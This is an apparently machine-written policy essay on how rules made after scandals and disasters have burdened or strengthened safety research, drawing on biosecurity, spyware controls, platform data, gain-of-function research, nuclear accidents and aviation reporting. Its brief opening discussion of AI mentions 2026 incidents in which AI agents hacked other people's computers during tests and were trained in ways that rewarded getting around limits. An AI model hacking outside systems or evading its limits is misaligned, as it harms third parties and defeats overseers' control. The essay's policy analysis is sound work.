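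Coates and Srinivasan also explain why the law kept its bad reputation. The fees that companies paid to auditors were easy to add up, but the value of frauds that never happened was far harder to estimate, so opponents had clear numbers to quote and supporters didn't. The difficulty of counting prevented frauds makes a strict accounting regulator look worse, whereas a strict drug regulator looks better than it should because people who might have lived are hard to count.

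So a rushed process is weak evidence that the resulting law will do harm, and better evidence that nobody has checked whether it will. Romano suggested requiring Congress to review, after a fixed period, any law it passes in an emergency. This seems sensible even if she was wrong about this particular law.

### Expectations for AI

Studies that apply these theories to AI incidents are hard to find, even though several obvious cases occurred in 2026. But people can check the theories' predictions against the text of bills.

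The main provisions of AI laws passed after an incident should closely resemble drafts written before it. The draft AI Kill Switch Act, a proposed American law, fits this pattern because it predates the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. A fair test would be to compare each provision with earlier drafts and check whether it would have prevented or limited the attack. If most provisions were new and aimed at what went wrong, such as unmonitored tests or training that rewarded agents for getting around limits, Kingdon's account would be much less convincing. An old draft may still be a good one, since specialists may have spent years improving it. A bill to protect outside testing will probably need a finished text and a trusted sponsor before the next incident, especially since a second scandal can get a stalled bill passed in weeks.

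People who help draft the rules are likely to get exceptions that suit them. In AI, large developers would get clear exemptions for their internal research, while academics and small testing groups would get vaguer ones or none. The regulator's later decisions may matter too, as they did for small companies under Sarbanes-Oxley. The Chamber of Commerce kept complaining on those companies' behalf until 2010. Independent AI testers have no comparable advocate, and a nonprofit that loses access to models for three years may close before the rule improves.

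The most visible feature of an incident will probably shape what the law defines and forbids, as company loans to executives did in 2002, when Congress banned them. In the summer of 2026 that feature was AI agents hacking into other people's computers during tests. A definition based on agents escaping containment would miss AISI's incident, because those agents had internet access by design. A definition based on attacks in general might also cover ordinary red-teaming. The loan ban also shows how quickly a moderate provision can become a strict one, and a single late amendment could likewise turn a duty to report hacking tests into a ban on them.

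*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the definition of "incident" affects what people monitor and report, and who is legally responsible. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes events in which an AI system very nearly caused real-world harm, while recent regulation tends to use narrower categories based on harm. AISI found no real-world harm from its July test, so the test would probably count as an incident under the database's definition but would not under a strict harm-based one. Regulators would learn more about near misses under the broader definition. Testers would also have more to report about themselves, and if reporting brought penalties, some might run fewer tests.

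## When have such rules burdened protective research?

Rules written after an attack or a scandal have hampered protective research in microbiology and social media, and very nearly did so in computer security. Cases like these attract attention because something went wrong, so they show that misdirected rules exist but not how common they are. Estimating that would also require counting the rules that caused no trouble, which people have little reason to study. The evidence also comes largely from people who had to obey the rules, and they tend to notice the burdens before the benefits.

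It can also be unclear whether the research was protective. In the long dispute over experiments that make viruses more dangerous, each side thinks the other is ignoring the real danger.

### Anthrax and the control of pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with some training in microbiology and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by pretending that his home was a laboratory. No law stopped him from having them, so prosecutors had to charge him with fraud. Congress responded in 1996 with a fairly light law that required laboratories to register with the government if they sent or received certain dangerous organisms and toxins ("select agents"). Congress also told officials to keep the agents available for research. According to Morse's *Pathogen Security* (2015), the American Society for Microbiology asked more than 11,000 members to comment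 on the draft rules, and officials adopted many of the suggestions. Morse helped lead the committee that designed the system, so he is not a neutral source.

In the autumn of 2001, someone sent anthrax spores through the American mail. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that had the bacterium, but the list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had not shared its samples since 1997 had never needed to register.

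Congress closed this gap with two laws. The Patriot Act of October 2001 made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a dangerous organism without a peaceful purpose. It also barred several groups from handling select agents, among them fugitives, users of illegal drugs and most citizens of countries that the United States considered supporters of terrorism. The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 required laboratories to register the select agents they possessed, secure them, accept inspections and submit their staff for background checks.

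These duties applied to everyone who worked with the listed organisms, including people developing vaccines and treatments. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of the researchers reported spending research money on security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules affected their ability to collaborate. Two microbiologists, Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, suggested that curators had destroyed many microbe collections to avoid registering them. Morse replies that nobody has good figures on this, and that some collections were already disappearing for lack of money.

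In 2010, Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University made the best attempt to measure the effect. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, left out those the rules wouldn't affect, such as review articles, and compared the totals with research funding. They did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that was not on the list. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

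| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The Scientist's headline, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, overstated this evidence. Papers also became more expensive for the unregulated bacterium, so the rules did not cause all of the increase. After allowing for that, the cost of a paper rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Even those figures probably overstate the effect of the rules, because government funding for the field rose sharply after the attack and scientists may have spent it on slower, more expensive work, such as trials in monkeys. The same rules covered both organisms, so it is hard to explain by the rules alone why the cost rose more for anthrax. Perhaps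 Ebola laboratories had less to change because they already worked under the strictest containment.

The total number of papers rose sharply after 2002, and more institutions joined the field. So the rules didn't shut the research down, though it might have grown faster without them. More scientists entered the field, but many soon left, a pattern the team did not find among *Klebsiella* researchers.

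The results on collaboration were mixed. American and foreign scientists wrote more Ebola papers together after 2002. They wrote fewer anthrax papers together, but the decline was in studies that did not involve live, dangerous bacteria. The rules on possession barely applied to those studies, so either scientists became more cautious than the law required or something else caused the decline. Most researchers the team telephoned thought collaboration had increased, but nearly all complained about the paperwork, and they described exchanging organisms with foreign partners as slow and tedious.

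Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, and only one of 3,412 shipments went missing. Supporters of the rules can cite this record, but nobody collected comparable figures before 2001. The register itself was a clear improvement. Gronvall (2008), in *Improving the Select Agent Program*, recalls that officials had not known how many laboratories held anthrax or how many people had access to it, which slowed the search for the attacker.

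The anthrax spores used in the attacks probably came from protective research. Investigators concluded that they had come from a federal laboratory, and the inquiry centred on the Army's own biodefence institute. The rules of 2002 were a heavy burden on ordinary researchers, but barring fugitives and drug users would do little to stop a trusted government scientist, the most likely kind of attacker.

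The government slowly corrected both faults. In 2009 its biosecurity advisers complained that scientists studying relatively mild organisms faced the same controls as those studying the worst ones. In 2010 President Obama ordered officials to identify the most dangerous agents, and a panel chose 13. Laboratories holding these must now keep assessing whether staff are suitable and train them to report suspicious colleagues. By then most researchers seem to have accepted regulation in principle. In one later survey, 93.4% agreed that the government should regulate these agents, although many worried that an accidental violation would harm their careers.

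Germany managed without a new biosecurity law after 2001. It relied on its existing safety laws, the oldest of which dates from 1900 and requires scientists who work with dangerous organisms to have a licence. But it had only hoaxes to deal with, so its government was under much less pressure.

### Spyware and the Wassenaar controls

In 2011 and 2012 journalists and researchers reported that European companies had sold spying software to governments that used it against dissidents. One of the best-known products, FinFisher, let its operator secretly take over a target's computer or phone. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that agree on which weapons and military technologies need export licences, added this kind of software to its list.

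The negotiators had to describe spyware in words a customs officer could apply, so they described what it does. They defined "intrusion software", roughly, as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's defences to take data or change how a program runs. The controls covered the tools for making, delivering and directing such software, and the technology for developing it.

Defenders use the same techniques. Antivirus programs "hook" into other software and change its code, and companies including Symantec and FireEye complained that the definition covered their products, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. A contributor to Just Security thought countries would struggle to write rules that covered FinFisher but not automatic updaters or information about security flaws.

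The control on technology was worse for researchers. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's software. To prove the flaw is real, she writes a short program that uses it to take over a test computer, then emails the program and an explanation to the company. Under the control, her explanation counts as technology for developing intrusion software, and emailing it counts as an export. If she needed a licence, she would have to wait for officials to grant it before warning the company, while criminals might already be using the flaw. Published information was exempt, so she could lawfully have posted everything online, but criminals would then have seen it as soon as the company did.

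In May 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed putting the controls into American law. It planned to refuse most licences for tools that exploited unpublished flaws, the flaws that researchers need to report. After many objections, the department withdrew the proposal.

American diplomats then brought security specialists to help renegotiate the text. One was Katie Moussouris, a researcher who had set up programmes that reward people for reporting flaws. She wrote in The Hill that the group wanted to prevent unintended consequences, especially disruption to the defence of the internet. CyberScoop reported that in December 2017 the members agreed to exempt disclosing flaws and responding to attacks, so researchers no longer needed a licence for either.

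The United States adopted its own version in 2021. It controls the tools for delivering and directing intrusion software, but exempts the underlying technology when people export it to report a flaw or respond to an attack. *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, calls the controls complex, and the department had to publish long guidance. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) includes a question about how the exemption works. Large security companies can pay a lawyer to read the answer, but this is harder for people who look for flaws in their spare time.

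The evidence of harm in this case is mostly prediction, because the 2015 proposal never took effect in the United States. The companies that warned about it were also protecting their sales. But the wording did cover plainly protective work, such as finding software flaws and reporting them to the maker to be fixed, and the negotiators accepted this when they changed the wording.

Correcting the rule took four years, even though the researchers had unusually strong allies. The rule threatened large companies' products as well as independent researchers' work, and the White House cybersecurity coordinator publicly welcomed the change.

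### Cambridge Analytica and platform data

The third group of researchers lost access without any new law. In March 2018, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, had collected the data through a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people took the quiz, but Facebook had also let the app collect information about their friends.

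Facebook responded by closing much of its API (application programming interface), which lets outside software request data automatically. Twitter and other platforms also tightened theirs. Academics had used these APIs to study how false stories spread, who receives abuse and how political campaigns work. Bruns argues in *After the ‘APIcalypse’* that the restrictions particularly damaged research on hate speech, trolling and disinformation. Deen Freelon, who studies political communication, was already writing about a "post-API age" in 2018.

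A group of researchers had warned about this at the time, expecting independent work, some of it critical of Facebook, to suffer most. One of them, Anja Bechmann, asked colleagues to list published work that relied on platform data and had an impressive collection within hours, according to Internet Policy Review's *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted*. Facebook offered a replacement scheme for academic research, but researchers would have to ask the company for access to study it.

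The danger was real, since the data leaked through an academic's app. But Facebook had already stopped apps from collecting most data about users' friends in 2015, so the restrictions of 2018 closed a route that was largely shut. Clavert (2024) calls the scandal an excuse, because Facebook had begun to restrict access for commercial reasons in 2015, as had LinkedIn. Bruns (2026), in *Nearly a Decade after the APIcalypse*, likewise describes the scandal as a "convenient excuse". Both are researchers whom the restrictions disadvantaged, and a company can want to protect its users' privacy and its own business at once. Still, the dates make it hard to blame the scandal for the whole decline in access.

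The restrictions also left untouched the larger source of data, which was the platforms' own collection. *Where Have All the Data Gone?* (2021) describes how platforms had spent years gathering personal information and selling it to or sharing it with companies that wanted people's attention. After 2018, Facebook could still study its users in detail, but outsiders could no longer do so to check its conclusions.

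Better figures exist for a later closure, when Twitter ended free access in 2023. Bruns reports a survey of 168 research groups, which found that about 60% of projects had stalled, ended or moved to another platform. Over half of the Twitter researchers had also cancelled projects for fear that the company or its owner, Elon Musk, would sue them. Groups whose work had collapsed were probably more likely to answer, so the survey may overstate the disruption. The closure was unrelated to Cambridge Analytica, but it shows how much research can depend on one company's permission. Outside testing of AI models also depends on such permission.

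The European Union eventually gave researchers a legal right to some data that they had previously needed permission to use. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers with no commercial interest in the results can ask for data that is already public, such as posts and the number of people who shared them.

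A researcher who wants a platform's internal data, such as records of what it recommends to people, applies to a national regulator. The regulator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, has disclosed who funds the research and can keep the data safe. The study must concern serious risks to society, such as harm to elections or children, or measures to reduce those risks. If the application passes, the regulator orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask the regulator to change the order if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would expose trade secrets or create a serious security problem.

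The procedure for requesting internal data opened on October 29, 2025, more than seven years after the scandal. In 2026 researchers have a right they lacked in 2018, but a regulator must still approve each request and the platform must comply. Platforms don't always comply. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

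### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

People generally agree that reporting a software flaw is less dangerous than spyware, but virologists disagree about how dangerous "gain-of-function" research is. In this research, scientists change a virus or other pathogen so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new species. Supporters think it helps prevent pandemics because scientists can use it to recognise dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines, while critics think a laboratory accident could start a pandemic.

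An invented example shows why the two sides find it so hard to agree. Suppose an escaped virus would kill 10 million people. An experiment with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing this would kill 100 people on average, so it would need to produce a very useful result to be worth doing. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, the experiment would kill one person on average and might easily be worthwhile. Such accidents are too rare for anyone to measure the difference directly, so reasonable people can disagree about whether the same experiment is a protective study or a serious hazard.

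The argument became public in 2012, after two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers agreed to a moratorium that lasted a year. In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous organisms at government laboratories, the White House paused federal funding for gain-of-function work on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* quotes Francis Collins, then head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), as saying that the agency had funded such studies because they helped show which new diseases might cause a pandemic.

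The pause also halted research with a more obvious use. MERS does not naturally make ordinary mice ill, so scientists including Ralph Baric were adapting the virus to mice so they could test treatments. This lets the virus infect a new species, but it doesn't obviously make it more dangerous to people. Officials later let some of the MERS work resume.

They may also have been too lenient. In 2016 an NIH committee considered a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that members privately discussed whether to examine the proposal more strictly, then relied on assumptions and allowed the experiments. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against this research, and its account does not show that the experiments were connected to COVID-19. If its account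 of the committee is right, the pause stopped some fairly safe work while work that worried the reviewers went ahead.

Soares wrote in 2022 that campaigners against this research had achieved approximately nothing after COVID-19. The United States did issue a new policy in May 2024, which covered a wider range of organisms and applied the closest scrutiny to reviving extinct ones. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of weak oversight, gave it an A minus, as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times. He was mainly disappointed that the public would not get details of the risky projects. But the agencies funding the research would still decide which experiments needed extra scrutiny, and the Trump administration suspended the policy before it took effect, according to Reason (2025).

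President Trump responded much more strongly. On May 5, 2025, he ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research until they had a permanent policy. So the large reaction that Soares had given up on came five years after the pandemic began. An election seems to have affected the timing more than any new evidence about the virus did, which is how Kingdon's theory would explain it.

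Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other experts thought its vague wording could stop valuable, low-risk studies, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Universities had spent months preparing for the 2024 policy. Two days after the order, NIH told them to identify dangerous work themselves and plan how to halt it, and said guidance would follow. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* noted that no other agency had issued instructions by May 9.

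NIH then made the pause much broader after an internal dispute. Staff at its infectious-disease institute listed projects that might fall under the definition, judged which ones did, and submitted a shorter list. NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overruled them and ordered a pause on the full list. NIH called the staff's assessment inappropriate because the final decision would be made through a process that the White House had yet to set up, according to a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. Pausing every doubtful project is a sensible precaution if the review takes a few weeks, but it becomes a serious burden on research if the review takes more than a year, as this one has.

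NIH paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. Some of the others were antibody studies with no direct connection to making a pathogen stronger. The American Society for Microbiology protested on behalf of several scientific groups that the work had already been closely reviewed.

The case that the research was protective is strong for tuberculosis. The disease kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so an escape from a laboratory is very unlikely to cause a pandemic. Mark Harrington, who runs the campaign organisation Treatment Action Group, argued that studying a pathogen means working on it, and that most such work doesn't make it more dangerous. One exception is that scientists sometimes create drug-resistant bacteria to learn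 how resistance develops, and such a strain would be harder to treat if it escaped. Those experiments warrant close review, but they are hardly a reason to stop research on antibodies.

The permanent policy was published on July 20, 2026, after its deadline. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for any experiment that is likely enough to produce one of seven results and is also capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The seven results include making an organism more harmful, easier to spread, resistant to treatment or able to infect new hosts.

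Adapting MERS to mice meets the first condition because it changes which animals the virus can infect. Whether the policy covers the experiment therefore depends mostly on the second condition, which would require a reviewer to decide whether the altered virus could do serious harm outside the laboratory. The policy does not prohibit developing medical countermeasures, but this protects the vaccine more clearly than the experiment that has to come first. A footnote tells reviewers to weigh the benefits of countermeasures against the risks, without explaining how. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch as saying that officials could apply the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive".

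Scientists who are unsure whether the rules cover their work have strong reasons to avoid that work. A researcher who fails to recognise and report a banned result can lose federal funding for up to five years, and agencies may treat one person's violation as the whole institution's. A cautious university might well discourage a harmless project rather than risk all its life-science grants. Allen Segal of the microbiologists' society told CIDRAP that he would rather the government invest in safer facilities and training (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

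Under the policy, a single independent board will review doubtful projects, normally within 90 days, so the agency that wants to fund an experiment no longer judges it alone. Such a board might have looked more closely at the Wuhan proposal. But the ban does not cover privately funded research, and officials acknowledge that stopping it would require a new law. A company could therefore carry out a dangerous experiment that a university with federal grants could not.

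The search for new viruses has raised a similar dispute. According to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026), in October 2026 NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but barred it from looking for unknown viruses in wild animals, a restriction that researchers consider at odds with the network's purpose. Finding a virus early could help people prepare for it, but collecting samples could also infect the collector or bring a virus that would otherwise have stayed in a cave into a city laboratory.

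NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the paused projects on hold until the review board exists and agencies have issued their own guidance. The policy gives agencies 120 days for this in one place (November 17, 2026) and 180 days in another (mid-January 2027). Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers with entries up to November 16, still described the projects as paused and included no NIH guidance on how to restart them.

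## When have disasters restrained the danger or built up safety work?

The rules on pathogens, spyware and platform data burdened people who were trying to prevent harm. After nuclear accidents, by contrast, many countries built far fewer reactors, and the industry did much more safety work. But power companies burned more coal and gas instead, and the smoke probably killed many more people than the accidents did. Disasters in aviation and computer networking led to new safety institutions without stopping either activity.

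### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, but little radiation escaped. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake with the same kind of valve eighteen months earlier, but noticed in time. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged colleagues to warn other plants, but they didn't.

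The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. It then made owners improve their instruments and control rooms, train operators better and plan for evacuations. These requirements addressed what had gone wrong and didn't hinder safety research.

The power companies also set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. It sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The grades aren't public, but the companies' chief executives hear them at a yearly meeting, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because another meltdown anywhere could have closed every plant, which gave each company a reason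 to care how badly the others ran theirs. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators slept on duty, and INPO then pressed the owner's board until senior executives left.

The accident also revived probabilistic risk assessment, a way of estimating how often a chain of failures will cause a meltdown. Suppose a pump fails once in 100 years, a valve then sticks 1 time in 50, and operators misread the situation 1 time in 20. Multiplying these gives one meltdown in 100,000 years. If better training reduces the misreading to 1 time in 200, the risk falls tenfold, so an owner can see that training would help more than a slightly better pump.

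A government study led by Norman Rasmussen had used this method in 1975. It found that small leaks and human error were more dangerous than the huge pipe break that regulators had mostly planned for. Critics attacked its figures, and the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979. Ten weeks later, a small leak and human error melted the core at Three Mile Island. In 1988 the NRC asked every plant owner to use the method to search for weaknesses.

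The average American reactor had about seven emergency shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO, the NRC and better equipment probably all contributed, but nobody has convincingly separated their effects. Safety institutions can weaken later. Lovering's *When Power Becomes a Liability* describes how President Trump fired an NRC commissioner without cause soon after issuing four executive orders on nuclear power, which raised doubts about the agency's independence.

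### Why reactors became expensive

According to the LessWrong post predicting that a disaster will curtail AI research, the response to Three Mile Island made new American reactors uneconomic. The timing only partly fits. Power companies eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and many of these cancellations came before the accident. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, borrowing had become expensive, and construction costs were already climbing. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus estimated in 2016 that these costs rose by about 23% a year across reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident.

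The new rules did hurt companies with half-built reactors. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) notes that regulators often change requirements during construction, which causes large cost overruns. Delay is expensive even if nobody has to rebuild anything. If a company has borrowed $2 billion at 12% interest, each year of waiting adds $240 million to the cost of the plant.

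Local politics seems to have raised the cost of nuclear plants separately from federal safety rules. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) reports that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. Federal safety rules applied in every state, so they can't easily explain the difference. Higher wages can't either, since they would have made coal plants more expensive too. Local opposition is a more likely explanation, because protests and lawsuits can delay a plant. The evidence is only suggestive, and nobody has a good figure for how much of the total cost increase came from the response to the accident.

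### Chernobyl

The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, happened during a safety test to see whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. The operators had switched off several protective systems, much as testers in the AI incidents of 2026 were running models with their filters off. Yet governments did not respond by restricting safety tests. Investigators could attribute the explosion to operators' mistakes and serious flaws in the reactor's design, including control rods that briefly increased its power as they went in. Soviet engineers modified the other reactors of this type, and countries agreed to tell one another about accidents that might affect them. GZERO Media (2026) also credits the disaster with faster shutdown systems and laws to protect nuclear workers.

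Construction of new reactors slowed sharply. Makarin and colleagues compared 34 countries before and after the accident and found that the yearly growth in operating reactors fell by about 0.3 per country. Almost all of the decline was in democracies. Over 38 years, this comes to 389 missing reactors:

0.301 × 34 countries × 38 years ≈ 389

They then used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2020 to estimate how much cleaner the air in the nearest city became when a nuclear plant opened, and converted the change into life expectancy. By this estimate, one more plant saves about 816,000 years of life, so 389 plants would have saved about 318 million years.

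The three economists warn against taking this figure literally, and there are several reasons to think it is too high. Reactors take many years to plan and build, so most of those that would have opened in the late 1980s depended on orders from the 1970s. In the United States, those orders had dried up well before Chernobyl. The calculation also counts the benefit of a whole plant for each missing reactor, although many plants have several reactors. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) treats the accident as only one factor in the industry's decline.

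The estimate also leaves out meltdowns that the missing reactors might have caused, but a rough calculation suggests that including them wouldn't reverse the conclusion. If companies had added 389 reactors evenly over 38 years, those reactors would have run for about 7,400 reactor-years. The world has had three meltdown accidents at power plants in very roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at that rate the added reactors would have had about one. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies expected Chernobyl to cause up to about 4,000 deaths among the people most exposed, and some other estimates run to tens of thousands. Even 60,000 deaths, at 20 years of life each, would be 1.2 million years of life, which is less than a hundredth of the estimate for air pollution.

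Building fewer new reactors did not necessarily make the existing ones safer, because owners met demand by keeping old reactors running past their planned retirement. Makarin and colleagues found that the average reactor in democracies became almost four years older, relative to reactors elsewhere, than it would otherwise have been, and that older reactors have more accidents. Limiting new AI models could have a similar drawback if developers were making each generation safer, because customers would keep using the older ones.

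The study also looks at who took advantage of the public's fear. Members of Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel companies were no less likely to vote for nuclear power before Chernobyl, but became less likely to afterward, especially in close votes. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave about 0.13 more anti-nuclear speeches a month than other members after the accident, compared with an average of 0.02. They did not start speaking more about hospitals or clean water, so a general concern for public health is an unlikely explanation.

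The increase in speeches came mostly in 1987, around a general election, rather than in the weeks after the accident. The miners had lost a long strike in 1985 against a government that wanted nuclear power partly so that it would depend less on them. This fits Kingdon's account, in which people who already have a proposal wait for a problem that suits it. An AI incident could give a similar opening to companies whose competitors publish their models' weights.

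### Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and planned to close the rest by 2022. The country had adopted that deadline about ten years earlier, and Angela Merkel's government had recently postponed it. After huge protests, the government returned to a version of the old plan.

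Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost of closing the reactors. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about demand, weather, fuel prices and the output of German power plants, then used it to predict each plant's output from 2011 to 2017 with and without the closures. Germany lost 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year and replaced more than half of it by burning more hard coal. Gas and imports made up most of the rest.

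| Effect of the closures | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution (about 1,100 a year) | 8.7 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 |
| Higher operating costs | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Lower accident risk and less nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Net cost (after rounding) | 12.2 |

The largest number in the table is uncertain. When Jarvis and colleagues used pollution-monitor readings instead of the plants' reported emissions, the cost of the deaths came to $4.3 billion, about half as much. In the version published in 2022, they put the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. They still concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident for the closures to be worthwhile.

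In the earlier model of a regulator who multiplies visible harm by a weight *w*, the 2020 figures would justify the closures only if *w* were above about 60. Even if nuclear power's accident and waste costs were ten times higher, *w* would have to be above about 6. Germans may have had reasons that the model omits, such as dread of losing whole towns to contamination. The government could also have avoided much of the harm by closing coal plants first. But 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. In *Out of phase*, Deschenes (2022) thinks this is partly because people can picture a nuclear accident but can't easily trace a death from air pollution to a particular power plant.

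After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down all its reactors, and electricity became more expensive as companies imported fuel to replace them. In a 2019 paper, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions where prices rose by different amounts. Where electricity became more expensive, people used less of it and more of them died in very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less. The researchers estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. No one died of acute radiation exposure from the accident, although the evacuation killed many elderly people.

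These cases suggest that fear after a disaster can restrict a dangerous technology quite effectively, at least in democracies. They support Tabarrok's worry about omission bias better than the drug evidence does, since the officials who closed reactors seem to have given little weight to the people who would die from the closures. But someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone would say that *H*, the harm from a bad decision, is far larger for AI than for a reactor, so restricting AI might be worth the lost benefits.

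### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On December 1, 1974, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had thought that a controller's permission to approach also meant it was safe to descend. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountaintop a few weeks earlier, according to *NASA’s ASRS Marking 40 Years* (Jackman, 2016). United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA, just as news of the near miss at Davis-Besse hadn't reached the people who most needed it.

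The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. In 1975 it invited pilots and controllers to report near misses, and offered not to punish them for most mistakes. After six months it had received no reports, according to the pilots' association AOPA. Pilots distrusted the FAA because it could suspend their licences, and many believed it had manipulated or left out data in an earlier study. Their union said someone other than the FAA would have to receive the reports.

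The FAA turned to NASA, the space agency, which already studied human error in flying and had no power to punish pilots. The new Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, explains how it worked:

1. A pilot or controller sent NASA a report within a few days of an incident.
2. NASA staff checked it for crimes and accidents, which they passed on to the authorities with the sender's name.
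3. An analyst telephoned the sender if anything was unclear, then removed the name and returned it as proof of reporting.
4. NASA stored the anonymous report in a database, searched for patterns and sent out warnings.

The FAA then punished no one involved in the incident, even if someone else had reported it. The exceptions included crimes, accidents, recklessness and deliberate misconduct.

The number of reports rose about tenfold once NASA took over. About 70% of them concerned human error, which people often hadn't admitted to anyone else. One report described a misunderstanding much like the one that had killed the passengers of Flight 514. Controllers near Las Vegas had let a pilot descend in the dark to 3,500 feet, where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. NASA already had a similar report from another pilot, so it alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure.

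The earlier attempts help explain why this one succeeded. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA ran a scheme for reporting near collisions that initially offered immunity. When the agency withdrew it, the number of reports collapsed and the agency abandoned the scheme. The 1975 scheme offered immunity but sent the reports to the FAA, and it failed too. Immunity seems to have been necessary but not enough, because pilots also needed a recipient they could trust.

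In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the immunity that pilots gained by filing reports with NASA. He said it had prevented 116 penalties against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency had completed 324. He also complained that one airline was handing its pilots blank forms so that they could protect themselves whenever they might have broken a rule. A congressman who examined Bond's cases replied that in about 28% of them, the FAA had failed to ask NASA in time whether a report existed.

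Under a compromise in place since 1979, only the person who files a report has protection, and someone with a previous violation could lose it. The FAA can still record that a pilot broke a rule, but doesn't impose a penalty. Reporting continued, and *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* gives a later figure of about 32,000 reports a year, up from 3,000 at first. Quite narrow immunity therefore seems to have been enough to keep people reporting once they trusted NASA. It is harder to say how many crashes the system has prevented. Its advisers admitted in 1979 that it had not yet caused any significant change in how the aviation system was organised.

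### The Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. He apparently wanted it to spread quietly, but it kept infecting the same machines until they were too overloaded to run anything else. People usually say it infected about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then connected, though this was little more than a guess. Within days, researchers at several universities analyzed the program and published ways to stop it.

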